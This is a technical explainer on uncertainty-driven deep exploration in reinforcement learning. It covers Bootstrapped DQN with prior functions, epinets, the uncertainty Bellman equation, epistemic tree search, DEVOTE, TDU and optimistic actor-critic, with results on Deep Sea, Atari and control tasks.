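In Bootstrapped DQN, the heads' value estimates for actions missing from the data differ only because of the random starting weights, and training can remove those differences. The 2018 paper by Osband and colleagues shows this by fitting a curve to eleven points, all with the value 0 except the rightmost. An ensemble of networks with different starting weights fitted the points exactly and showed almost no uncertainty, even far from the data. Resampling the data created uncertainty to the right of the points but almost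 none to the left, where every resample contains only zeros.

Their solution is to add a fixed random network pₖ, the prior function, to each trained network fₖ:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

The scale β sets how much the members disagree before they have data. Suppose one member's prior function contributes 0.70 to the value of an action that has always returned 0. Training moves fₖ to −0.70 for that action, so the two sum to the correct value, 0. If the prior function contributes 1.30 to the value of an untried action, no data push fₖ towards −1.30, so the sum can stay high. Part of the −0.70 may carry over to the untried action and lower its sum, depending on how similarly the network represents the two actions.

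The prior function has to appear on both sides of the training error:

[ r + γ max (fₖ + βpₖ)(s′, a′) − (fₖ + βpₖ)(s, a) ]²

The target uses the older copy of fₖ, while pₖ never changes. Suppose a member's prior function adds 1.30 to the value of "try" in the three-state example and its trained part is 0. If the target left out the prior function, it would value C at 0, and training would move the value of "on" in B to −0.10. The member would still prefer "try" in C, but its value estimates would give it no reason to go there.

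A similar method starts each network from random weights and penalizes it for moving away from them. With fixed features and noisy data, this penalty and a separate prior function both give exact posterior draws, like the noisy fit in RLSVI. In deep networks, the penalty had very little effect. Osband and colleagues suggest this is because a network has far more weights than outputs, so penalizing changes to the weights is a poor way to control the values. The starting weights also affect how well the network trains, and using the prior function instead allows them to be chosen for that purpose.

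They compared the versions on Deep Sea grids without the bomb, with N up to 60, using ensembles of 20 members, five seeds and at most 500,000 episodes. All the ensembles did much better than epsilon-greedy, but only the one with prior functions solved the large grids, with a learning time that grew roughly as N³. An agent with a bonus of β/√n did much worse at every β they tried, even though it used the true visit counts. Dropout, which switches off random units, and NoisyNets, which add learned noise to the weights, need less computation but also failed on large grids, even after tuning.

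A second test used a pole hanging from a cart. The agent had to swing the pole up. It got a reward only when the pole was upright, nearly still and centred, and it lost 0.1 each time it moved the cart. Only the agent with prior functions achieved a positive total reward. It learned to stay still when β was small and took longer to unlearn its initial values when β was large.

### How many members an ensemble needs

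Larger ensembles solved larger grids in the 2018 experiments, but the benefit levelled off early. On a Deep Sea grid with N = 25, Osband and colleagues also found little gain beyond about 20 members.

The three-state example suggests why, and when 20 might be too few. RLSVI makes a new draw before each episode, so an unlucky draw affects only one episode. An ensemble has only K draws, and if none of them makes the trip look worthwhile, the agent stays at home until training changes its values. With independent draws of Z, the chance that all K draws are unlucky is as follows.

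| Members | No draw above 0.2 | No draw above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 25% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

With a total penalty of 0.2, 20 members are plenty. If the penalty is 1.5 standard deviations, there is a one-in-four chance that none of the 20 members will attempt the trip. The penalties in Deep Sea are tiny, so results on that grid may underestimate the number of members needed for problems where exploration carries larger penalties.

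### Epistemic neural networks: one network with a random input

Training 20 separate networks takes about 20 times the computation of training one. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a design that needs less computation. A single network takes a second input z, called the epistemic index, and its output varies with z where data are missing. An ensemble is a special case in which z is a member's number. If z is instead a vector of normally distributed numbers, one network can represent an unlimited number of value functions.

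The specific design is the epinet, a small network added to an ordinary one:

Q(s, a, z) = base(s, a) + learned(φ(s), z) + prior(s, z)

The last two terms also give one number per action. The features φ(s) come from the last layer of the base network, and the prior term is again a fixed random function. The agent draws one z per episode and follows the values it gives. In each training step, it draws 128 recorded transitions and 20 indices and reduces

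[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′, z) − Q(s, a, z) ]²

for each combination. The gradient from the epinet doesn't change φ, so the uncertainty estimate can't disturb the features of the base network.

Because the prediction and the target use the same index z, a high value at the end of a path can raise the earlier values for that z. If the epinet estimates the value of "try" as exactly z, an index of 1.30 leads to a value of 1.10 for "on" in A, as in the earlier examples. If the target used a separately drawn index, training would average over that index and the earlier values would no longer vary with z.

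The index z also needs enough dimensions. If z is a single number and the epinet's output is linear in z, all uncertain values rise and fall together or in exact opposition, even if they are unrelated. More dimensions allow some values to vary independently.

The 2023 paper also gives evidence about which kind of uncertainty estimate matters. Suppose an agent has many actions that return 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, and one action that always returns the same value, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance of a 1 on the next try is one half for every action, so the agent can't identify the action worth investigating by predicting single outcomes. It can by predicting two outcomes together, because two results of that action always agree, while two results of any other action agree only half the time.

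In a test with 1,000 actions whose reward probabilities came from a random neural network, the agents' performance had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of such joint predictions and −0.01 with the quality of predictions of single outcomes. This is consistent with Janz and colleagues' argument that correct variances for individual Q-values aren't enough for posterior sampling.

On the *Behaviour Suite*, the epinet performed about as well as a large ensemble with prior functions while using orders of magnitude less computation. Only these two designs consistently solved large Deep Sea grids. An ensemble whose members differed only in their starting weights did about as well as a single DQN, which casts doubt on the 2016 finding that random starting weights are enough.

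The epinet is more sensitive to the scale of rewards than the other designs. Before learning began, each agent with a prior function took 100 random actions and rescaled its prior to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the states it visited. Even so, the epinet's performance depended somewhat on the scale of its prior.

### A second output for the variance

The uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE) needs no ensemble at all. O'Donoghue and colleagues added a second output to DQN that gives a variance u(s, a) for each Q-value. After each move, the agent takes these steps:

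1. Read the features φ(s) from the last layer and compute the local uncertainty ν = φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the inverse matrix that the agent keeps for the action it took.
2. In the next state s′, draw a standard normal number ζ for every action, and choose the action a′ with the highest Q + βζ√u.
3. Compute the target ν + γ² u(s′, a′), or just ν if the episode has ended.
4. Move u(s, a) towards this target.
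5. Update the Q-values as in an ordinary DQN, and update Σ.

The discount is squared because it applies to a variance. With γ = 0.99, 60% of the standard deviation remains after 50 steps. Without the squaring, 78% would remain, which would overstate distant uncertainty.

O'Donoghue and colleagues block the gradient from the second output before it reaches the shared layers. This is meant to keep the variances, which change constantly as the agent explores, from disturbing the features that the Q-values depend on. The second output still uses those features, so it measures similarity between states in a way that suits the task. For example, a change in the background that doesn't affect the score should add little uncertainty.

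They call the result a heuristic because it breaks most of their theorem's assumptions. Atari games can return to earlier states, the policy keeps changing, and the network solves the equation only approximately.

| Design | What carries the uncertainty backward | Extra computation compared with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN, ten heads | each head's own target | less than 20% more time |
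| Ensemble with prior functions | each member's own target, including its prior function | one full network per member, trainable in parallel |
| Epinet | the same index in prediction and target | one small additional network |
| UBE output | γ² times the next variance | about 10% fewer frames per second |

The UBE output needs little compute and is easy to add to an existing agent, but its separate variances are better suited to forming upper estimates than to making random draws. The other three designs produce complete value functions that an agent can follow for a whole episode.

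### What the Atari experiments found

Atari scores are usually scaled so that random actions score 0% and a human expert scores 100%. On 49 games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human level about 30% faster on average than DQN with epsilon-greedy, although the two agents' best scores were roughly similar. Osband and colleagues note that in many Atari games small rewards always lie along a good path, which helps dithering methods such as epsilon-greedy. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but didn't properly learn from it, while DQN got no reward in 200 million frames.

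In 2018, O'Donoghue and colleagues tested two versions of the UBE on 57 games, with three seeds and 200 million frames per game. The one-step version uses the target in step 3 above. The other sums the discounted local uncertainties over 150 steps before using an estimate of u.

| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with epsilon-greedy | 79% | 689% | 21 |
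| DQN with a reward bonus | 77% | 473% | 24 |
| UBE, one-step | 95% | 776% | 26 |
| UBE, 150-step | 126% | 440% | 35 |

The median is more informative than the mean here because very high scores in one game, Atlantis, distort the means. The reward-bonus agent used the same local uncertainty as the UBE, but it added the square root of that uncertainty to the reward and still needed epsilon-greedy to perform well.

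Both UBE versions updated their Q-values one step at a time and differed only in how fast uncertainty spread, so comparing them isolates the effect of that speed. With one-step targets, uncertainty 150 decisions away needs about 150 successive updates to reach the first decision, and by then the agent may have changed its policy or learned what it was uncertain about. The longer target carries the uncertainty back to the first decision in a single update.

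The increase from 95% to 126% suggests that slow propagation limited the one-step agent, even though both versions are based on the same equation. Longer sums are noisier, so 150 steps isn't necessarily the best length. In Montezuma's Revenge, the one-step version reached about 500 points in 200 million frames. With a slightly higher β and 500 million frames, the 150-step version reached about 3,000.

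A year later, Janz and colleagues reported higher scores for Successor Uncertainties, which draws one set of reward weights per episode. They tested it on 49 games with three seeds.

| Agent | Median score | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 209% | 38 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 160% | 33 |
| UBE | 107% | 25 |
| DQN with epsilon-greedy | 100% | 24 |

Successor Uncertainties scored higher than Bootstrapped DQN on 36 games and higher than the UBE on 43. Neither comparison appears to have used the strongest version of the competing method. Bootstrapped DQN ran without prior functions, because no Atari scores with them were available. The UBE's score of 499 in Montezuma's Revenge is close to the one-step version's score, so the table probably leaves out the 150-step version. Successor Uncertainties scored 0 in that game, so a high median across Atari games doesn't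 imply success in those where rewards are rarest.

These results all come from variants of the 2015 DQN design. Since then, the epinet has greatly reduced the computation needed to represent many value functions, and other researchers have added value uncertainty to agents that plan ahead or learn a policy directly.

### Carrying uncertainty through a search tree

AlphaZero and MuZero choose each move by Monte Carlo tree search. They simulate many continuations, store them in a tree, and average the results for each branch. A neural network estimates the value of the state where each simulation stops. AlphaZero knows the rules of its environment, while MuZero plans with a learned model. Both usually favour branches that they have simulated rarely, but this preference depends on how often the search has visited a branch, not on how much the agent has learned from its environment.

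Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, added that second kind of uncertainty. Each simulation works as follows:

1. At the end of the simulated path, take the variance of the state's value from a network trained on the UBE.
2. Move back along the path, and at each step multiply the variance by γ² and add the uncertainty about that step's reward.
3. At each branch, average the standard deviations of all simulations that passed through it.
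4. In the next simulation, add β times this average to the branch's estimated value before choosing where to go.

AlphaZero needs this too, even though it knows the rules, because its value network has learned only from states it has visited.

The average in step 3 is an upper bound, because simulations that use the same networks share their errors. In the three-state example, suppose ten simulations go "on" from A, and six reach "try" while four stop in B. If Z has a standard deviation of 1, the average is 0.6, which is exact because the same Z enters six of the ten results. The UBE would average the variances instead, giving a standard deviation of 0.77.

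Oren and colleagues compared their agent on Deep Sea with one that used the same kind of UBE network but left uncertainty out of the search. Searching with uncertainty reduced the number of samples needed, both with the true rules and with MuZero's learned model. With the learned model, the agent that searched without uncertainty solved N = 40 in only two of five runs, and N = 50 in none. Searching with uncertainty probably helps because each search brings uncertainty from many steps ahead to the current decision at once, as the 150-step target does, before the network has learned to predict it.

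Another test of the method used programming tasks in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which a program is a list of memory addresses. The agent got a reward only for a correct program. The harder task was to copy the input to the output. Its known solution has six addresses with 16 options each, or about 17 million combinations. Over 15 seeds, the new agent found a correct program with far fewer samples than AlphaZero. It was faster still when it counted visits by a program's input and output instead of by the complete state, because it then looked for instructions that changed what the program did.

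Oren and colleagues point out that Janz and colleagues' criticism of the UBE doesn't apply to their agent, because it acts on upper estimates instead of independent random draws. A learned model adds another difficulty, since its simulated states become less reliable with every step. Oren and colleagues propose a correction for this, but their MuZero agent explored successfully without it.

### Value uncertainty in policy-gradient methods

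Policy-gradient methods train a network to output action probabilities directly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used example, makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning the action led to a better result than a value network predicted. PPO clips each update to limit how far the probabilities can move.

Before they added uncertainty to PPO, van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith studied whether a distribution over values converges when an agent repeatedly fits it to targets drawn from an older version of itself. In *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, they prove that it does if each round applies a Bellman update to the targets and adds noise that is independent of them. Each round multiplies the distance from the final distribution by at most γ, and for a fixed policy the mean of the final distribution is the ordinary value.

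The process can converge to the wrong spread, because independent noise from different rounds partly cancels. The same happens when RLSVI draws new noise for each pass. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever and gets the same unknown reward at every step, and its estimate of that reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the state's value should have a standard deviation of 1, but the process converges to 0.23. Keeping the same noise in every round would give the correct standard deviation, but it breaks the theorem's condition that noise and targets are independent.

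Van der Vaart and colleagues' version of PPO replaces the value network with an ensemble. Each member computes its own advantages, and their standard deviation across members sets the clipping range, which varies from half to twice its normal size. The agent therefore changes its policy more when the members agree. They report better performance in several environments, but the method uses uncertainty to make the agent learn more cautiously, not to direct it to unfamiliar states.

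*Deep Gaussian Process Proximal Policy Optimization* (Van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena, 2025) replaces both the policy and value networks with deep Gaussian processes, layered statistical models that give a variance with every prediction. The agent draws a random value for each state it visits and computes advantages from these draws, so the advantages vary more where the value is uncertain.

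Van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena tested the method on two simulated walking tasks, with three runs each. At the end of training, it reached an average return of 2,525 on Walker2D, compared with 742 for PPO. On the more complex Humanoid task, it reached 248, compared with 350 for PPO. When they lowered gravity to the moon's level after training, PPO scored higher on Walker2D and the method scored higher on Humanoid. The method took more computation than PPO, and they caution that the differences depend on the settings and the length of training.

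This design may not explore deeply, for two reasons. First, the model learns its value distribution from observed returns, so the spread reflects randomness in those returns as well as a lack of data. Second, the agent makes a separate draw in each state, so the draws along a path don't consistently steer it toward the same distant unknown. O'Donoghue's epistemic-risk-seeking method avoids the second problem because its values already include uncertainty about later steps.

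## How it fails in neural networks, and how to find the fault

In a neural network, uncertainty about a rarely tried action can disappear at any point between that action and the first decision. Diaz-Bone and colleagues looked for such losses in the uncertainty estimate, the Bellman updates that carry it backward, and the training of the policy that acts on it. They found a fault in each and combined their fixes in an algorithm called DEVOTE.

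DEVOTE is an actor-critic method for actions that can take any value in a range, such as the force applied at a joint. An agent can't compare the Q-values of infinitely many actions, so it trains one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to output actions with high estimates.

### Uncertainty that vanishes between the data

Like the epinet, DEVOTE's critic combines a trained network with a fixed random prior function, both of which depend on an index z. Training cancels the prior at the state-action pairs in the data. The uncertainty that remains at other pairs depends on how far this cancellation spreads.

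Suppose a state is a single number x and every prior function is a straight line. Two points determine a line, so a network that uses another straight line to cancel the prior at x = 0 and x = 10 cancels it everywhere. The uncertainty at x = 5 is then zero, even if the agent has never been near that state. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found a similar problem with the usual priors, which are small random networks. In a test with three clusters of 50 data points, the prior functions were nearly straight, and the agent's uncertainty estimates were low in the gaps between clusters, where its predictions were wrong. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks had the same problem.

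In 2018, Osband and colleagues had left open which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning. DEVOTE builds them from m random waves:

g(x, z) = √(2/m) · Σ cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The phases bᵢ are uniform between 0 and 2π, and the frequencies ωᵢ are normally distributed with standard deviation 1/ℓ. Each z has its own 1,024 waves, enough that the prior's values at two points a distance d apart have a correlation of about exp(−d²/2ℓ²). If the length scale ℓ is 1, the correlation between the prior's values at x = 5 and at either data point is about 0.000004, so cancelling the prior at 0 and 10 hardly affects it at 5.

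To test these Fourier priors, Diaz-Bone and colleagues took eight standard regression data sets and withheld the middle third of the data along one input. They measured how often a badly predicted point from the gap had a higher uncertainty than a familiar point. This happened 84% of the time with the Fourier prior at ℓ = 0.25, compared with 75% for the usual prior and 73% for a bootstrapped ensemble. But the ensemble's uncertainty had a higher average correlation with the size of the error (0.30, against 0.18 for the Fourier prior). The Fourier prior is therefore better for finding where data are missing, but not for estimating how wrong the predictions are.

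The method also needs a meaningful distance between states. Deep Sea agents usually receive each cell as a list of zeros with a single 1, so any two cells are equally far apart and almost any random prior can distinguish them. Changing ℓ made little difference in Deep Sea. In camera images, a small shift of the view can change every pixel. Diaz-Bone and colleagues did not test DEVOTE on images.

### Ensembles whose members become alike

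Ensemble members should agree about states they have plenty of data on, but it is a fault if they agree about states that none of them has seen. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, trained an agent with two Q-networks on the game Catcher and measured how similarly the networks represented its states every 500 episodes. Similarity was low after 500 and 2,000 episodes, when the agent scored relatively well, and very high after 1,000 and 3,000, when it scored worst.

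This was a single run, and it doesn't show whether similarity caused the low scores. Sheikh and Bölöni also used their ensembles to reduce overestimated values, not to explore. As a remedy, they rewarded the networks for having weights of unequal total size, which at least doubled the return in one game and raised it by at least half in another. But an exploring agent needs networks whose predictions differ, and weights of unequal total size don't guarantee that. Doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights can change the total size without changing any prediction.

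Members can also agree when the available data cannot determine the answer. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes two places, the first of which gives labels that are fair coin flips. The second always gives the same label, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. No amount of data from the first place reveals the label at the second, but a single visit to the second does. Similarly, a million episodes on the left of the Deep Sea grid would not reveal what the chest holds.

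Young proves that disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to zero in such a case. If training leads every member to the correct prediction of 50%, a measure based on disagreement shows no uncertainty. Young also finds that when networks instead fit a fixed data set exactly, their disagreement is proportional to the scale of their random starting weights, so doubling that scale doubles the measured uncertainty without any change in the data. A designer therefore has to choose the initial spread deliberately, for example through the scale of a prior function, and check it against the size of the rewards.

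Making members as different as possible can also hurt their performance. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) shows that individual members of a diverse ensemble can perform much worse than an agent trained alone, because most of their training data comes from episodes other members controlled. Storing more experience did not reliably help, and using fewer members gave up some of the ensemble's benefits. Lin and colleagues reduced the problem by improving the features the members learn. From outside, this fault looks like poor exploration, but comparing one member with a single agent trained for the same number of steps can reveal it.

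### False rewards from the prior

Fixing the prior does not guarantee that its uncertainty travels well. With f for the trained part, f⁻ for its older copy and g for the prior, the training error has the same form as in earlier designs with prior functions:

[ r + γ (f⁻ + g)(s′, a′, z) − (f + g)(s, a, z) ]²

Both g terms are fixed numbers, so we can group them with the reward:

[ r̃ + γ f⁻(s′, a′, z) − f(s, a, z) ]², where r̃ = r + γ g(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z)

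The trained part therefore learns from a false reward r̃. In the three-state example, suppose that for some z the prior adds 0.5 to "on" in A and 1.2 to "on" in B. Without discounting, the move from A has a false reward of −0.1 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, although its true reward is −0.1.

This does no harm when the values are stored in a table, because the added amounts along a complete path sum to minus the prior value of the first state-action pair, and the estimate adds that value back. But a neural network fits the false rewards only approximately, and each Bellman update passes the resulting errors back to the values of earlier states.

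The length scale affects both this fault and the collapse between data points. The table assumes a prior with standard deviation 1, no discounting, and an exact observation one unit away from the point of interest.

| Length scale ℓ | Standard deviation left one unit from the observation | Standard deviation of the false part of r̃ for a move of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
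| 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 7.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

A short length scale preserves uncertainty close to the data but adds large false rewards. A long one does the opposite.

The symptoms are overestimated values and uncertainty that is about as high in familiar states as in unfamiliar ones. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested for both by freezing a half-trained policy, so that its true values could not change, and training only the critic for two million steps. In each of two simulated tasks, they ran the policy 16 times from each of 120 test states to measure its actual return. In Cartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole, ordinary training produced nearly uniform uncertainty and slightly overestimated the values. In Cheetah, a running task, it overestimated them badly when ℓ was small.

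### Separate networks for reward and uncertainty

DEVOTE avoids the false reward by splitting the trained part into three networks:

Q(s, a, z) = b(s, a) + c(s, a, z) + e(s, a, z) + g(s, a, z)

Each network has its own target:

1. The base network b learns ordinary Q-values from the rewards, with target r + γ b(s′, a′).
2. The corrector c learns −g at visited state-action pairs. What is left of c + g, called the residual, is near zero there and can stay large elsewhere.
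3. The third network, e, learns how much residual lies ahead, with target γ (c + g + e)(s′, a′, z).

Suppose the prior for some z adds 1.30 to "try", which the agent has never taken. The residual is 1.30 for "try" and zero for both "on" moves. Without discounting, e becomes 1.30 for "on" in B and then for "on" in A, while b still learns only from the real penalties.

With this split, the critic's values in Cartpole were closer to the measured returns, and its uncertainty was low in familiar states and high elsewhere. The split also helped in Cheetah for length scales of 2.5 and above, but not consistently for shorter ones. Both versions still predicted values poorly in parts of the rarely visited region.

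For exploration, DEVOTE makes one more change and carries back the absolute value of the residual. Its exploring actor maximizes the base value plus the average of e + |c + g| over all z. Signed residuals of +1.30 and −1.30 would cancel in that average, but their absolute values do not. Normally distributed residuals with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 have an average absolute value of 0.80.

The change turns the uncertainty into an exploration bonus, and this bonus overstates the uncertainty of paths with many independent unknowns. With signed residuals, the agent could also sample one plausible value function from this network, but now it can't.

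DEVOTE also underestimates the penalties on long trips. It trains a second actor to exploit what the agent knows, and calculates the base value as if this actor made all later decisions. In the three-state example, the exploiting actor would stop in B, so the base value of "on" in A is −0.1. The exploring actor therefore weighs the novelty of "try" against one penalty, although the trip includes two. On a path of twenty moves, it would count a total penalty of 0.1 instead of 2, and could set out on trips whose penalties exceed their likely reward.

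A third weakness appears when rewards are noisy. The corrector's target, −g, contains no noise, so the residual can vanish after a few visits even if the agent needs hundreds of tries to learn the average reward. The agent may then stop exploring too early, as RLSVI does when its noise variance is too low.

### Values whose uncertainties do not match

Even without false rewards, a network may be unable to represent the right uncertainty at every step. Maintaining a full belief about every weight in a network takes too much computation, so many agents either put all their uncertainty in the last layer or treat that layer's uncertainty as independent of the rest. Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied such agents in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*.

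Suppose the last layer has a single uncertain weight with standard deviation 1, and the features of "on" in A, "on" in B and "try" are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The Q-values then have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. For an agent committed to "on, on, try", all three standard deviations should be 1, because each value includes the same unknown reward. The features may fit the average values well and still give "on" in A only a fifth of the standard deviation it should have.

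Adding weights to the last layer helps only up to a point, because the average Q-values have to satisfy one Bellman equation for each state-action pair, and a layer with n weights has only n averages to adjust. Flennerhag and colleagues prove that the layer can't satisfy all the equations once more than n + 1 pairs have distinct values and non-zero errors. A similar limit applies to the variances, for which the layer has at most n² covariances to adjust.

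(Their condition for correct variances leaves out local uncertainty. At "try" it would require a variance of zero, so even a perfect belief would violate it. Adding a local term, as the uncertainty Bellman equation does, repairs the condition, and there are still usually too many equations for the number of weights.)

Vashishtha found that Bayesian Deep Q-Networks, which model uncertainty only in their last layer, did not solve Deep Sea. Their features are fixed numbers even for states the agent has never visited, so the agent treats its description of those states as certain.

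### Disagreement about errors instead of values

Flennerhag and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty about the temporal-difference error, the gap between a Q-value and its target. For one observed transition, ensemble member k has the error

δₖ = r + γ Qₖ(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a)

The signal, called Temporal Difference Uncertainties (TDU), is the standard deviation of δₖ across ensemble members. If all values are too high by the same amount b, the bias in δ is (γ − 1)b, which is one hundredth of b in magnitude when γ is 0.99. The paper's second theorem extends this to biases that vary between steps, provided successive biases have the same sign and similar sizes.

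The three-state example suggests a simpler reason why the signal works. Suppose four members value "try" at 1.30, 0.15, −0.65 and −0.80, and each has correctly carried its own value back to "on" in B. All four errors for "on" are then zero, so TDU is zero. It should be, because the agent would learn nothing from another trip from B to C. For "try" itself, each error is the observed reward minus the member's own estimate, and TDU is 0.96. TDU therefore behaves like a local uncertainty that other networks can carry backward.

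The agent trains ten ordinary value networks and ten exploring ones, and picks one of the twenty at random for each episode. The exploring networks learn from the reward plus a bonus of β times TDU. Adding the bonus to the ordinary networks' reward instead would create a feedback loop, because uncertainty would raise the values and higher values would raise the uncertainty.

Flennerhag and colleagues also tried using the spread of the Q-values themselves as a bonus, either on the reward or when choosing actions. Neither did as well as TDU, which they attribute to bias. Double counting could also explain the result for the reward bonus, because the spread of the Q-values already includes uncertainty about later steps.

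### Deep Sea with chance

In the stochastic version of Deep Sea, a move right fails with probability 1/N, and a single failure puts the reward out of reach for that episode. Flennerhag and colleagues tuned each method separately and ran it on grids from N = 10 to N = 50.

Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions solved the deterministic grids but did much worse on the stochastic ones. Successor Uncertainties also did well on the deterministic grids but failed almost completely on the stochastic ones. Only TDU came close to the best possible score on both. Even with a large bonus, it needed prior functions to reach full performance.

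Flennerhag and colleagues take these drops as clear evidence of mismatched uncertainties. But their theorem doesn't cover the Bootstrapped DQN they tested, which used a complete, separate network for each ensemble member. Successor Uncertainties also ignores uncertainty about transitions, which is consistent with the result. On a grid with N = 50, there is a 63% chance that the first attempt to move right fails in at least one of the 49 cells before the chest. In a tabular agent, such a failure would make the rest of the path look unreachable. The experiment shows that these agents fail when transitions are random, but not which of the two faults is responsible.

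TDU also helped in harder games when Flennerhag and colleagues added it to R2D2, a version of DQN that trains on many machines at once. They ran eight seeds for 20 billion steps. The average score on seven hard-to-explore Atari games rose by about 30%. In Montezuma's Revenge it rose from 2,061 to 5,233, but in Pitfall it stayed at zero. The best β differed between games, and a bonus that helped exploration could hurt performance in games with frequent rewards.

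### Pessimistic critics

Actor-critic agents often cancel optimism on purpose. The actor seeks out actions that the critic overestimates, so two popular methods, SAC and TD3, train two critics and use the lower estimate. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, point out that this is the same as subtracting one standard deviation:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

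The lower of two critics' estimates equals their average minus their standard deviation. If the critics value "try" at 0.8 and −0.4, their average is 0.2, but the agent uses −0.4 and stops. The less data the critics have on an action, the more they tend to disagree, and the lower the estimate the agent uses. Ciosek and colleagues call this pessimistic underexploration. The symptom is an actor that settles on a narrow range of actions around a false peak in the critic's estimates. SAC also rewards randomness, which keeps that range from shrinking to nothing but does not direct the agent towards actions it has rarely tried.

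Optimistic Actor-Critic still trains on the lower estimate but explores with an upper estimate, the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It shifts the exploring policy towards actions with higher upper estimates and limits the size of the shift to keep training stable. It learned a simulated humanoid walking task from less data than the best earlier methods. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) lets the designer set the degree of optimism separately for the critic and the actor.

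An upper estimate alone doesn't produce deep exploration if both critics learn from the same target, as they do in Optimistic Actor-Critic. In the example, the lower estimate makes "stop" the better choice in C, so both critics move towards a value of −0.1 for "on" in B. Their disagreement about "try" doesn't reach B, so adding the critics' disagreement to the value estimate when choosing an action there has no effect. DEVOTE doesn't use the minimum and limits overestimation by other means.

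To test for this fault, a builder can replace the minimum with the average of the two critics and give each critic its own target. If the agent then visits new states, pessimistic value estimates were limiting its exploration.

### A policy that stops adapting

An exploring agent changes its own goal, because each visit to a state lowers the residual there. The most novel states therefore keep changing, and both the network e and the exploring actor have to adapt. Neural networks that train for a long time on changing targets can lose the ability to learn, a problem known as loss of plasticity. If this happens, the agent keeps returning to places that are no longer new.

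Diaz-Bone and colleagues showed this in a U-shaped maze without rewards. After 250,000 steps, agents with and without a remedy had both explored the area around the start. After 500,000 steps, only the agent with the remedy had moved on into the other corridor. The agent without the remedy also had a growing share of dormant neurons, which are units whose average activity is at most 5% of their layer's average.

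The remedy is a soft reset, which at fixed intervals moves every weight part of the way to a new random value:

θ ← (1 − λ) θ + λ θ₀

With λ = 0.5, half of each old weight remains. DEVOTE resets only e and the exploring actor, so the agent keeps what it has learned about rewards. Stronger resets led to better coverage of the maze over four million steps, with five seeds per setting.

Counting dormant neurons is useful but insufficient as a test. A moderate reset strength reduced their number almost to zero, but the agent still explored too little. Comparing a map of the residual with a map of recent visits is a more direct test because it shows whether the agent is heading for states that are still new.

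### How well DEVOTE explores

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four baselines, all built on SAC and run with five seeds per environment:

- Plain SAC explores only through randomness in its actions.
- Random network distillation (RND) rewards the agent for the error of a network that learns to imitate a fixed random network. This is the squared residual of a single prior.
- The Thompson sampling baseline is an ensemble with ordinary prior functions, and the agent follows one member per episode.
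- SOMBRL rewards uncertainty in a learned model of the environment.

The first three environments had no reward, and the measure was coverage, the share of the state space the agent visited. The other two had a frequent reward that trained the agent in a basic skill and a large one-time reward for reaching a goal.

| Environment | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea, N = 50 | 500,000 | DEVOTE matched the best baseline |
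| PointMaze (a spiral maze) | 5 million | DEVOTE had the highest coverage, and RND failed |
| Cheetah | 5 million | DEVOTE had the highest coverage |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot has to go around a wall) | 40 million | DEVOTE had the highest return, and RND was the only baseline to reach the goal |
| PickAndPlace (a robot arm carries a cube to a raised target) | 40 million | DEVOTE had the highest return, and RND covered less than plain SAC |

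DEVOTE's main advantage is consistency, since each baseline did poorly somewhere. Thompson sampling did well in PointMaze but added little in Deep Sea or Cheetah. Its weak result in Deep Sea is surprising, because Flennerhag and colleagues' Bootstrapped DQN solved grids of that size in the standard test, which has the same 10,000 episodes (500,000 steps). The actor-critic version may be a weaker agent. Covering the grid without rewards is also a different test from finding the treasure despite penalties.

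Removing one part of DEVOTE at a time showed that the separate losses helped in all three reward-free environments. Soft resets mattered most in PointMaze, where the frontier keeps moving along the spiral. In Cheetah, the Fourier prior and the way the agent carries uncertainty backward mattered more.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale ℓ for each environment from four values, based on how well the agent explored in preliminary runs. PointMaze needed ℓ = 1 and Cheetah needed ℓ = 7.5, and the wrong choice strongly reduced coverage. Someone with a new problem would have to repeat that search. DEVOTE also has no theoretical guarantee of efficient exploration.

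### Checking an agent

The following checks start with behaviour, which needs no access to the networks, and then look inside.

Success on one small Deep Sea grid proves little, because even random actions soon open the chest there. A better test is to run the agent on several grid sizes N with the same settings and plot learning time against N on log-log axes, where polynomial growth gives a straight line. Vashishtha's single-network agent, for example, had a slope of 1.45 up to N = 50, so doubling N multiplied its learning time by about 2.7. With random actions, going from N = 10 to N = 20 multiplies the learning time by 1,024. A curve that bends sharply upward means that the uncertainty isn't reaching the first decision or that the agent isn't acting on it consistently.

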